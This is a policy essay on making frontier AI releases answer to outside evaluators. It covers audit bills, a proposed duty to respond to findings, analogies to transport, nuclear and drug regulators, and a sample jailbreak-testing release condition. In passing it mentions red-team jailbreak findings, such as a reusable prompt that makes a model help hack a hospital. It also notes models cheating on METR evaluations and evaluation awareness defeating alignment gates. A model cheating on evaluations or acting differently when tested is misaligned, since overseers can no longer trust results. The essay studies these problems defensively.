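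The draft also gives auditors a broader task than Illinois does. Besides checking compliance, they would assess whether the company's measures are adequate to address catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore conclude that a company had followed its framework but that the framework was too weak.

Two other provisions would tie the audits more closely to individual models. The director of CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial modification to a model. Auditors might also have to issue a supplementary report if a model's unexpected capabilities cast doubt on an earlier conclusion. As the Future of Privacy Forum describes them, neither provision would make a company wait for the auditor before releasing the model. Audits every six months would still lag behind releases, because OpenAI launched three of its four models between April and September.

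Attorneys general could ask a court to order a company to comply, which might in principle interrupt a launch. But they would need to show that the company had broken the law, and releasing a model after an adverse finding would not by itself break it.

The draft would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI after deployment, but it is hard to say whether a law that requires testing or changes to a model before release regulates development or deployment.

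The timing could leave a short gap between state and federal audits. If Congress passed the draft on 1 March 2027 and the ban on state laws took effect at once, Illinois could not start its audits in January 2028, and companies would have until March 2028 to hire a federal auditor. The federal audits would be more frequent and more demanding than those in Illinois. The Illinois law already lets a company comply through a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

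The draft has not advanced in its original form. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which appears to be a narrower bill on frontier oversight, according to the National Law Review. The bill keeps independent audits and a uniform national standard, and sets companies' duties according to their size.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objects that auditors would make subjective judgements without standards to guide them. The sponsors had presented their draft as "the start of a serious national conversation", which leaves room to add standards before it becomes law. The draft also addresses part of the problem by licensing auditors and requiring them to disclose their methods and the limits of their assessments.

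TechNet's objection is strongest against audits that judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, and two competent auditors could likewise disagree widely about how much risk remains. The objection is much weaker against compliance audits, because checking whether a company ran a test it had promised to run requires little discretion.

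Companies already make the same subjective judgements about their own models, and they have a financial interest in the answer. The lack of standards is a good reason not to let one auditor's opinion automatically block a release, but the same concern applies at least as much when a company approves its own release.

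## A duty to answer findings before release

Weak testing standards are a good reason not to let an evaluator block a release, but a company can still explain why it disagrees with a finding. Under a duty to respond, the company must answer each serious finding in writing before releasing the model, but it keeps the final decision. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to this today, though it doesn't require a separate answer to each finding.

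### The procedure

Consider again the company that plans to launch on the 30th. On the 16th, it learns that a reusable prompt got its model to help with hacking a hospital in 14 of 20 attempts. A full duty to respond would work like this:

1. The evaluator grades the finding against definitions written before the test. Working help with an attack on a hospital would count as serious.
2. The evaluator sends the finding to a named executive who has the power to delay the launch, and to the board committee responsible for safety.
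3. The executive answers in writing by a deadline, say the 23rd. The company can fix the problem, restrict the release (for example, by offering cyber tasks only to vetted customers), or reject the finding and give its reasons.
4. If the company chooses a fix, the evaluator tests it.
5. The company publishes the finding, its answer and the result of the retest, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
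6. If the 23rd passes without an answer, the evaluator notifies the regulator, and the company can't launch until it has answered.

The company can end the hold in the last step at any time by answering the finding. It could reject the finding and launch the same afternoon, as long as a named person first gave a reason that others can check.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require its executives to pass external feedback on to the board, a gap that sending findings straight to the board would close. A company could adopt the whole procedure by writing it into its safety framework. In Illinois, the attorney general could then seek a penalty if a large developer didn't follow it.

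The definitions of severity need care. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting "critical" cyber incidents, the term still had no settled definition. If a company and an evaluator start arguing about what "serious" means on the 16th, they may not agree by the 30th.

The evaluator needs a deadline too, because an understaffed evaluator could otherwise delay every release. The institute criticises a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI that would let a developer release its model if CAISI didn't finish in time, because the rule's effectiveness would then depend on CAISI's staffing. A reasonable compromise would let the developer release the model after the evaluator's deadline if it answers the findings it has already received and discloses that the test was unfinished.

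### Recommendations after transport accidents

Other industries have used similar procedures for decades. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but can't order anyone to make them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply formally to each recommendation within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether they intend to adopt all of it, part of it or none of it, and give a timetable for any changes they adopt and detailed reasons for any they refuse. The NTSB publishes each recommendation and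 reply in a free database. For airline safety, the Secretary also reports to Congress every year on refusals and unfinished work, and explains any missed deadlines.

The NTSB asks companies and other recipients to follow much the same procedure. Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* requests a reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent. A recipient can propose another way to achieve the same aim. The NTSB grades each reply and, if it isn't satisfied, can keep the recommendation open and ask for updates at least once a year.

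The NTSB has issued more than 15,600 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. That rate isn't directly comparable with the Belfer result that 86% of significant-risk findings had no documented company response. The NTSB grades the replies itself and counts changes that took years, while the Belfer researchers counted only mitigations that a company had publicly attributed to a finding.

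Recent figures are less favorable than the long-run average. In 2025, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. But those totals exclude many disputed recommendations because they remain open. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation's agencies were still open after replies that the NTSB considered unacceptable, including 60 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly 25% of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had either ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash.

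The legal duty to reply may matter less than the public record and the follow-up. The NTSB closed 125 recommendations in 2025. Of the 43 addressed to the Coast Guard and the department's agencies, 36 (84%) ended acceptably. Of the 82 addressed to other recipients, most of whom the 90-day law doesn't cover, 77 (94%) did. These recipients may have had easier tasks, since a company can often change its own manual faster than an agency can write a regulation. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that recipients without a legal deadline ignore the NTSB. NTSB staff also followed up by email or phone 138 times in 2025 to get replies.

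Recipients of safety recommendations seem to act fastest on narrow, urgent ones. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The final report, in early 2026, made 50 recommendations. Six months later, the NTSB said that the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious safety gaps behind the accident. AI companies likewise seem more willing to fix a specific flaw than to delay a launch.

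### The nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Secretary of Energy on the safety of the sites where the United States builds and maintains its nuclear weapons. It can't give orders, but the law makes refusing its advice more work.

Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*, the board sends the Secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments. Once the board publishes the final recommendation, the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, and the board can grant up to 45 more. If the Secretary rejects any part, the board must either reaffirm its advice or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasoning and send it to six committees of Congress. The Secretary can therefore refuse a recommendation, but only by rejecting it twice and explaining the second rejection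 to Congress, which controls the department's budget.

After accepting a recommendation, the Secretary must produce a plan within 90 days and complete it within a year, or explain the delay to Congress. If the board identifies an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the President makes the decision.

The department has used this procedure to disagree openly. In October 2021, it published the Secretary's final decision on a recommendation about nuclear safety requirements and the reasoning behind it (Department of Energy, 2021). The board has also had to press for a clear answer. According to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019), the board gave the department until late September 2019 to accept or reject its advice on perceived safety defects at a plant in Texas.

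However, accepting a recommendation doesn't guarantee that it will be carried out quickly. *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer* (Jacobson and Fletcher, 2014) reported that the department accepted advice on emergency preparedness but warned that it would miss the one-year limit for implementation. These cases show how the procedure works, but not how often it makes the sites safer.

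The law treats access similarly. The Secretary can deny the board information only if the person asking lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. If the board made its request in writing, the Secretary must give written notice of the denial. The Secretary and the board both report denials to Congress twice a year. An equivalent rule for AI would have required OpenAI to explain why SecureBio received four days with GPT-6 Astra instead of the agreed five.

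### Advisory committees and the limits of the comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on some drugs and medical devices. The committees' votes don't bind the agency, but it usually follows them. An official who overrules a committee has to expect questions from doctors, patients and Congress. This suggests that outside experts can influence decisions without a veto if they are credible and people can see when the decision-maker departs from their advice.

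But the FDA doesn't sell the drug, so it has much less to lose than the manufacturer if it follows a negative vote. The Secretaries of Transportation and Energy likewise decide as public officials who answer to Congress. An AI company that accepts an adverse finding may lose revenue and fall behind a competitor. The closest equivalent in these examples is a manufacturer or airline that receives a recommendation from the NTSB, but by then an accident has usually already happened.

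This difference also affects the evidence. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in 2024, the NTSB established that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. AI evaluators mostly warn of harm that hasn't happened yet, and their methods are less mature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. AI companies will therefore have good reason to reject findings more often than an airline would, so the duty should let them reject a finding if they explain why.

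The procedures would also have to move much faster for AI. Closing a recommendation "usually takes several years", according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The nuclear process can take about a year and a half from first draft to completed work, even without extensions. At OpenAI's 2026 release pace, an answer on the NTSB's 90-day schedule could arrive after the next model had replaced the one in question.

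Finally, Congress created both boards, and they can press the same point for years without losing their role. An AI evaluator that kept publicizing a company's refusal might not get access to that company's next model.

The features most worth copying are therefore a separate answer to each finding, a requirement to accept or reject it, a public record that stays open, and someone whose job is to follow up. The comparisons can't show how much each feature contributes, because these bodies use them together.

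### Two proposals for AI

Two papers from autumn 2026 apply similar rules to AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how licensed private assessors should report their results. For each material deficiency, the assessor would describe the problem and state what evidence would show that the company had fixed it. The company would then have a set period to correct the problem or dispute the finding, and would document its actions and reasons for the assessor and the public body that oversees it.

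The assessor would retest any correction and check that it hadn't caused related problems elsewhere. If the company disputed a finding on technical grounds, a panel of other assessors would review it. Unresolved issues would stay visible in the record. Stating the required evidence in advance is especially useful before a release, because the company's engineers know what they have to demonstrate and the assessor can't raise the standard later.

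The second proposal is stricter and covers a narrower subject. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that AI now writes so much of the leading companies' code that staff no longer understand it. They propose that auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff could request corrections to the auditors' draft report and appeal against the final version.

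If the staff fail, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work. A senior executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline, and the pause ends only when the auditors have verified the fix. After repeated failures, a unit could lose its authority to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases.

Bodkin and colleagues' proposal goes beyond a duty to respond, because the result itself stops the release. But two of its rules would also suit a duty to respond. If the audit meeting doesn't take place within the time allowed, the work goes on hold until it does, so staff can't avoid a bad result by being unavailable. Existing limits stay in force during an appeal, so the company gains nothing by prolonging it. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with such audits, and the pilot they suggest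 would not require the company to restrict anything.

### Retesting a fix

A retest with too few attempts can easily miss a remaining problem. Suppose the company patches the hospital problem and the evaluator repeats the original 20 attempts. If the model still gave dangerous help in 5% of attempts, it would have about a 36% chance of passing all 20. With 60 attempts, that chance would fall to about 5%. The evaluator's first report should therefore specify how many attempts the retest will use and what result is acceptable.

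The evaluator should also try new prompts, because a patch might block the exact wording in the report but fail against a paraphrase or translation. The evaluator should include some legitimate requests too, because a filter that blocks every question about hospital networks would otherwise pass the retest, even though it would keep the people who defend those networks from getting help.

A successful retest applies only to the version the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. If the company changes its safeguards again after the retest, it should either repeat the relevant tests or disclose that the retest covered an earlier version.

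### How long this would take

AEF-1 recommends 20 business days for most evaluations, which would take up nearly all of the US government's 30-day window under the June 2026 executive order. If the government began 20 business days of testing on Monday, 5 April 2027, it would finish on Friday, 30 April, and the window would close on Tuesday, 4 May. The company would have two business days to read the findings, answer them, repair the model and have it retested.

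A more realistic schedule looks like this:

| Step | Business days | Dates in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 20 | 5–30 April |
| Company receives graded findings and corrects factual errors | 2 | 3–4 May |
| Company answers in writing | 5 | 5–11 May |
| Company repairs the problem | 5 | 12–18 May |
| Evaluator retests | 5 | 19–25 May |
| Executive and board committee consider the result | 3 | 26–28 May |

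The company could launch on Tuesday, 1 June, after a US public holiday. A 60-day window would last until 3 June and leave a few days to spare.

The times after testing are assumptions, but they seem plausible, based on recent cases, when the problem is a faulty safeguard. In one case, SecureBio delivered its final report a week after it received the updated GPT-6.2 Astra. A problem that requires retraining the model could take much longer to fix. In that case, the company could delay the launch, start with a restricted release, or launch anyway and explain why.

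Evaluators can save time by reporting serious findings as soon as they confirm them. If the evaluator reported the hospital problem on 14 April, the same steps would end on 12 May instead of 28 May. Some of these steps would overlap with the remaining tests, which should move to the repaired version once it is ready. But the whole process would fit into the 30-day window only if the evaluator reported the problem by the end of the second day.

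Most models would not need the full 60 days. In the first worked example, the test flagged 128 of every 1,000 models. If only flagged models used the extra 30 days, the average added delay would be about four days per model. The rule should therefore set a standard window of 30 days and extend it only when a serious finding needs to be resolved.

### Objections

Publishing findings could help attackers. If a company announced that a particular kind of prompt defeats its cyber safeguards, criminals would start looking for it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and giving the public a statement of what the assessor examined, the overall result and its limitations. The nuclear law similarly exempts classified information from publication.

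In the public version of its answer to the hospital finding, the company could say that an evaluator had found a serious weakness in the cyber safeguards, that the company had chosen to fix it, and that the fix had passed a retest. None of this would reveal the prompt. Deciding what to publish is harder if the company rejects the finding and launches with the weakness still there, because attackers could learn from even a vague statement that a weakness exists. The company could reasonably delay publishing the technical part of its reasons, but the board and the regulator should receive them before launch.

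Evaluators might also exaggerate, calling a minor problem serious to attract attention or to make the company reply. Written definitions and the chance to correct factual errors before the finding is final both limit this. A company that still disagrees could ask a second evaluator to review the grade, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, and the public record could show how often reviewers had lowered each evaluator's grades. Exaggeration also does limited damage because a "serious" label only requires the company to write an answer, not to withhold the model.

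Companies could probably manage the number of answers required. The Belfer researchers counted 211 adverse findings in 449 reports, or about one for every two reports. A company that received ten reports before a launch might have to answer about five findings.

A more serious problem is that written answers could become a checkbox exercise, a risk Brundage and colleagues also see in audits. A company could meet the deadline by replying to every finding that it "has considered the issue carefully and is confident in its layered safeguards", which would give readers no useful information.

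The rule could require the company to support its answer with evidence and make it specific enough to be proved wrong. For instance, if the company relied on its monitoring to catch the hospital prompt, it would have to give the evaluator the logs from a test. The evaluator would then grade the answer publicly, as the NTSB does. An inadequate answer would stay on the public record, where customers, insurers and regulators could see it when they looked at the model. A knowingly false answer could also expose the company to penalties under laws such as Illinois's.

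This discourages empty answers, but it can't prevent them. The 197 recommendations still open after unacceptable replies show that even government agencies can tolerate public criticism for a long time. A company that expects to earn far more from an early launch than it would lose in reputation can write a poor answer, accept the bad grade and release the model on the 30th.

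## Making release conditional on an outside result

Under conditional release, a company has to wait to launch a model until an outside result meets a standard set in advance. A rule that only requires the company to respond to findings would let it launch even if its response was poor. Most American proposals for mandatory testing require a test but let the company release the model whatever the result. The June 2026 executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, so a general federal condition on release would probably need an act of Congress. Buyers, insurers and courts can apply some of the same pressure without one.

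### A sample condition

The details of a release condition matter a great deal, so it helps to have one written out. This one covers cyber safeguards, and its numbers are invented:

1. The rule covers any model that, with its safeguards off, can complete an agreed simulated attack on a company's network.
2. The developer may not give outsiders access to a covered model, except for testing, until an evaluator that the regulator appoints has certified it. The evaluator tests the exact version the developer will release, with the safeguards customers will get.
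3. The evaluator's experts spend up to 80 hours looking for a reusable prompt that defeats the safeguards. They then try their best prompt on 200 prohibited requests.
4. The model passes if the prompt works 4 times or fewer and fails if it works 16 times or more. Any other result is inconclusive.
5. After an inconclusive result, the evaluator repeats the 200 attempts once, with new requests. If that result is inconclusive too, the developer may release the model only to vetted customers until an improved version passes.
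6. A model that fails stays on hold until the developer has changed it and the new version passes. The evaluator has 20 business days for the first test and five for each retest. If it misses a deadline, the developer may release the model to vetted customers while the test continues.
7. The developer can appeal to a panel of independent experts, which has ten business days to decide, and then to a court. The hold continues during the appeal.
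8. The developer needs a new certificate if it retrains the model, weakens or replaces a safeguard, or gives the model new tools for acting on other computers.

Suppose the company that plans to launch on the 30th gets its result on the 16th. If the prompt worked 3 times out of 200, the model passes and the company can launch on time.

If the prompt worked 140 times, the model fails. The company repairs the filter by the 23rd, and the evaluator finishes the retest a week later. The best prompt the evaluator can now find works twice, so the company launches on the 31st, one day late. A problem that required retraining would cause a much longer delay.

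If the prompt worked on 9 of 200 requests, the result is inconclusive, because the observed rate is 4.5% but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. The evaluator then tries 200 new requests, and the prompt works on 11 of them. The company can offer the model to vetted customers on the 30th, but everyone else has to wait for a version that passes.

The limits of 4 and 16 come from a target rate of 5%. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass by luck about 2.6% of the time. One with a rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would fail about 86% of the time.

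Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A company that could submit the same 5% model ten times would have almost a one in four chance of passing at least once. The sample rule therefore allows one repeat and requires a change to the model after a failure.

The condition has an 80-hour limit because UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A rule that no jailbreak may exist would keep every model off the market, so the condition has to specify how much effort the evaluator should make. UK AISI needed only six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

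If the evaluator is late, the rule allows a limited release in the meantime, which gives both sides a reason to finish the test.

### What the American proposals would do

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

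The programme would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them, but the bill doesn't make release depend on the results. A developer that had cooperated fully could receive an alarming report and release the system the same day. The bill doesn't require the tests to be finished before release either. Under the bill, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on certification and licensing, so a release condition might follow later.

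OpenAI published its own proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), on 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed the executive order. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), the proposal would require the most capable models to undergo federal evaluation before public release, but regulators would not decide whether companies could deploy them. CAISI would do the testing, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that several of the blueprint's provisions, including the one on evaluations, apply based on "severe risk", a term the blueprint does not define.

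By September, OpenAI was asking for something that sounds stricter. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests. A gate should block the release of a model that fails, so this could amount to a release condition, depending on who set the standard and who judged the result.

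Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed two bills. The first, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer guidance for "voluntary" action by the developer. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the bill doesn't make release wait for the tests, provide for tests that run late or set up a way to resolve disagreements about the results.

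The bill would fine a developer at least $100,000 a day for withholding its model from the NSA, but only after a warning and seven days to comply. To comply, the developer would have to withdraw the model from the market and give the NSA access. Withdrawal would therefore depend on whether the developer had given the NSA access, regardless of whether the model was safe.

Warner's second bill went further by proposing an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The article does not describe a power to block a release over a bad result, but the board might have achieved the same effect by including a test threshold in its standards.

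On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass this bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

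Cruz had been negotiating a bill of his own with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that their draft would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests and had not settled how much power the government would have. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

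The strictest proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass.

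| Proposal | Tester | Must a test take place before release? | Could a bad result block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | Department of Energy | The developer must take part, but the tests need not be finished | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI | Yes, unless CAISI misses its deadline | No |
| Warner's first bill, July 2026 | NSA | The NSA must get access 21 days before, but need not finish | No |
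| Warner's second bill, September 2026 | AI Safety Board | The board must get access 45 days before | Not directly, but possibly through the board's standards |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft, September 2026 | Not agreed | Not agreed | Yes, subject to challenge in court |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | A new federal department | Developers would need federal approval | Yes |

Other proposals could make release depend on an outside result. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act in the House would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions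 posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An outside result could prompt the use of this emergency power, but a company would not need to pass an evaluation before an ordinary launch.

California came close to adopting a general rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Because "unreasonable" is much vaguer than a limit of 4 in 200, the rule would have been broader but harder to apply before a launch.

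Requiring a test has some value even if release doesn't depend on the result. The government would learn about hazards before the public was exposed to them, and a company that received a bad report would find it hard to claim ignorance later. But a compulsory test has little effect on the release decision if the company intends to launch the model whatever the test shows.

### How drug approval works

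A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company pays for the clinical trials and usually runs them, while FDA staff check the data and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Companies and the FDA can agree on the design of a major trial in advance, including what it will measure. This makes it harder for a company to redefine success after a disappointing result.

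When the FDA turns down a drug application, it sends a letter listing the deficiencies. The company can fix them and reapply, withdraw or ask for a hearing. If the FDA misses its target date for a decision, the drug stays off the market. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a missed deadline would instead allow the model to be released.

The FDA also sorts changes made after approval by risk. A company needs approval before making a major change to how it manufactures a drug, but can list a minor one in its next annual report. AI developers change their products far more often, so a release condition needs similar tiers. Without them, developers would either need a new certificate for every change, which would be unworkable, or keep the old certificate even after the product had become substantially different.

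The comparison with drug trials is weakest on measurement, because trials measure what happens to patients, whereas most tests of AI models measure something that may or may not lead to harm. Trials also take years, but a frontier model can be out of date within months. These differences favour making release conditional on narrow requirements that can be tested quickly, rather than on a general judgement that the model is safe.

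### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners also need government approval before they can carry passengers, but the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. It does so because it lacks the staff, and sometimes the expertise, to check everything itself. Governments have the same problem with AI.

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful late in development, and the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the change.

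A House committee investigating the crashes found that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents who did this delegated work said they had felt undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, giving the FAA more control over which employees do the work and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

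Evaluators could miss a late change to an AI model. The sample condition therefore covers the exact release version and lists changes that require a new test, though it still relies on the company to report them. An evaluator could check for unreported changes by comparing the released model with the version it certified.

The case also shows that an agency with the power to stop a product may not use it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came before the software was ready. A rule that automatically imposes a hold after a failed test makes this mistake less likely.

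### Binding a company without a licensing body

A government agency can refuse to buy a model until an outside evaluator has passed it. American agencies already do something similar with cloud services, which generally need a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme before agencies can use them. Purchasing rules can be quicker to adopt than a licensing law, but a company could sell a tested version to the government and an untested one to everyone else. An agency could prevent this by buying only from companies whose public models have also passed, but many companies might then give up the contract.

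An insurer could refuse to cover losses from a model that had not passed an agreed test. This would affect only companies that need the cover, and Trout's figures suggest that the largest technology companies don't. It would therefore constrain start-ups most, unless the law required all companies to have insurance.

**Negligence.** American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a drifting barge. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

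*B* < *P* × *L*

In the first worked example, a flagged model had a 25% chance of a hazard that would do 100 units of harm, and delay cost 8 units. A company that released the model would be negligent by this formula, because delay cost less than the expected harm of 25 units. The company would wait if it expected to pay for all of the harm instead of a quarter of it.

An outside finding helps a victim prove that the company knew about the danger. The company also could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals were just as careless. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them at the time. But victims would also have to prove that the release caused their injury, which is difficult if a criminal used the model, and a very large loss could bankrupt the company before it paid. Liability can also discourage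 testing, since a company that never commissions a test has no bad result that could be used against it in court. Compulsory testing would remove that incentive, but legal protection for certified companies, as in California's SB 813, could weaken the threat of a lawsuit.

A company can face penalties for misleading a regulator. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, after two of its pilots misled officials about MCAS. American law also prohibits materially misleading statements to investors. This is increasingly relevant to AI companies because some are heading towards very large share offerings, as Senator Brian Schatz said during the debate on Warner's bill. A company with an unresolved jailbreak would take a serious risk by telling investors that its safeguards had passed outside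 testing. It could still release the model as long as it said nothing misleading about the safeguards.

### Industry pacts and the antitrust suit

Companies could also agree among themselves not to release a model that fails a common test, which would ease the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. The legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have called for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The Authority has power because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a government agency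 supervises it.

Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, WLRN reports. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

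The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and executives can publicly express the same opinion without making one. A signed pact would prove that, so the dispute would be about whether the pact restrained competition unreasonably. Good intentions might not be enough to defend it. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition itself was dangerous because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

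An agreement that no company will release a new model before June looks like an antitrust problem because it limits competition directly. An agreement that each company will wait until its own model passes a published test is easier to defend. Companies could still compete on price, quality and speed, including how quickly they make a model safe enough to pass. The antitrust risk would be lower still if independent experts set the threshold, outsiders could use the same test, and each company made its own launch decisions without sharing its plans. A waiver or official guidance would help, but companies can separately adopt the same release condition without either.

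### Objections

**The tests aren't good enough.** METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, so if release had been conditional on a 100-hour limit, that scoring choice would have decided whether the model passed. Evaluation awareness is an even harder problem for OpenAI's proposed alignment gates, and a misleading pass would have the force of law.

This is a good argument against putting a number on every risk, but it applies much less to safeguards, where others can easily reproduce a finding. Legislators could start by making release conditional on outside findings about safeguards, and require developers to respond to findings that depend more on judgement.

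**Companies will train to the test.** Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could do it less deliberately, by training on published test questions until the score is acceptable. Evaluators can make this harder by writing new prompts for each test and keeping them secret until the test is over. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing and, where feasible, blind evaluations. In the sample condition, the experts search for whatever prompt works best, so a company can't prepare by blocking a fixed list of prompts.

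Large companies will benefit from a testing requirement, because a test that costs the same for everyone is a bigger burden for a start-up, and they may welcome rules that keep competitors out. Basing the requirement on a model's capabilities limits this problem, since most start-ups don't build models that can attack a network unaided. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's limit of 10²⁶ operations is easier to check in advance but could miss a smaller model with dangerous abilities. The government could pay for the tests of start-ups that are covered, since exempting a small company with a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of the rule.

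A published threshold, deadline and right of appeal would limit politicians' ability to misuse a veto. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators pressed the administration in August 2026 over its unpredictable treatment of new models and its opaque standards for judging their risks. They had in mind the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, which officials imposed without any release condition to limit their discretion. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is more open to abuse than a limit of 4 in 200, because officials would have to judge what counts as imminent and catastrophic. But it could also deal with hazards that nobody had thought to write a test for, which is a good reason to have both the power and the limit, with prompt access to a court.

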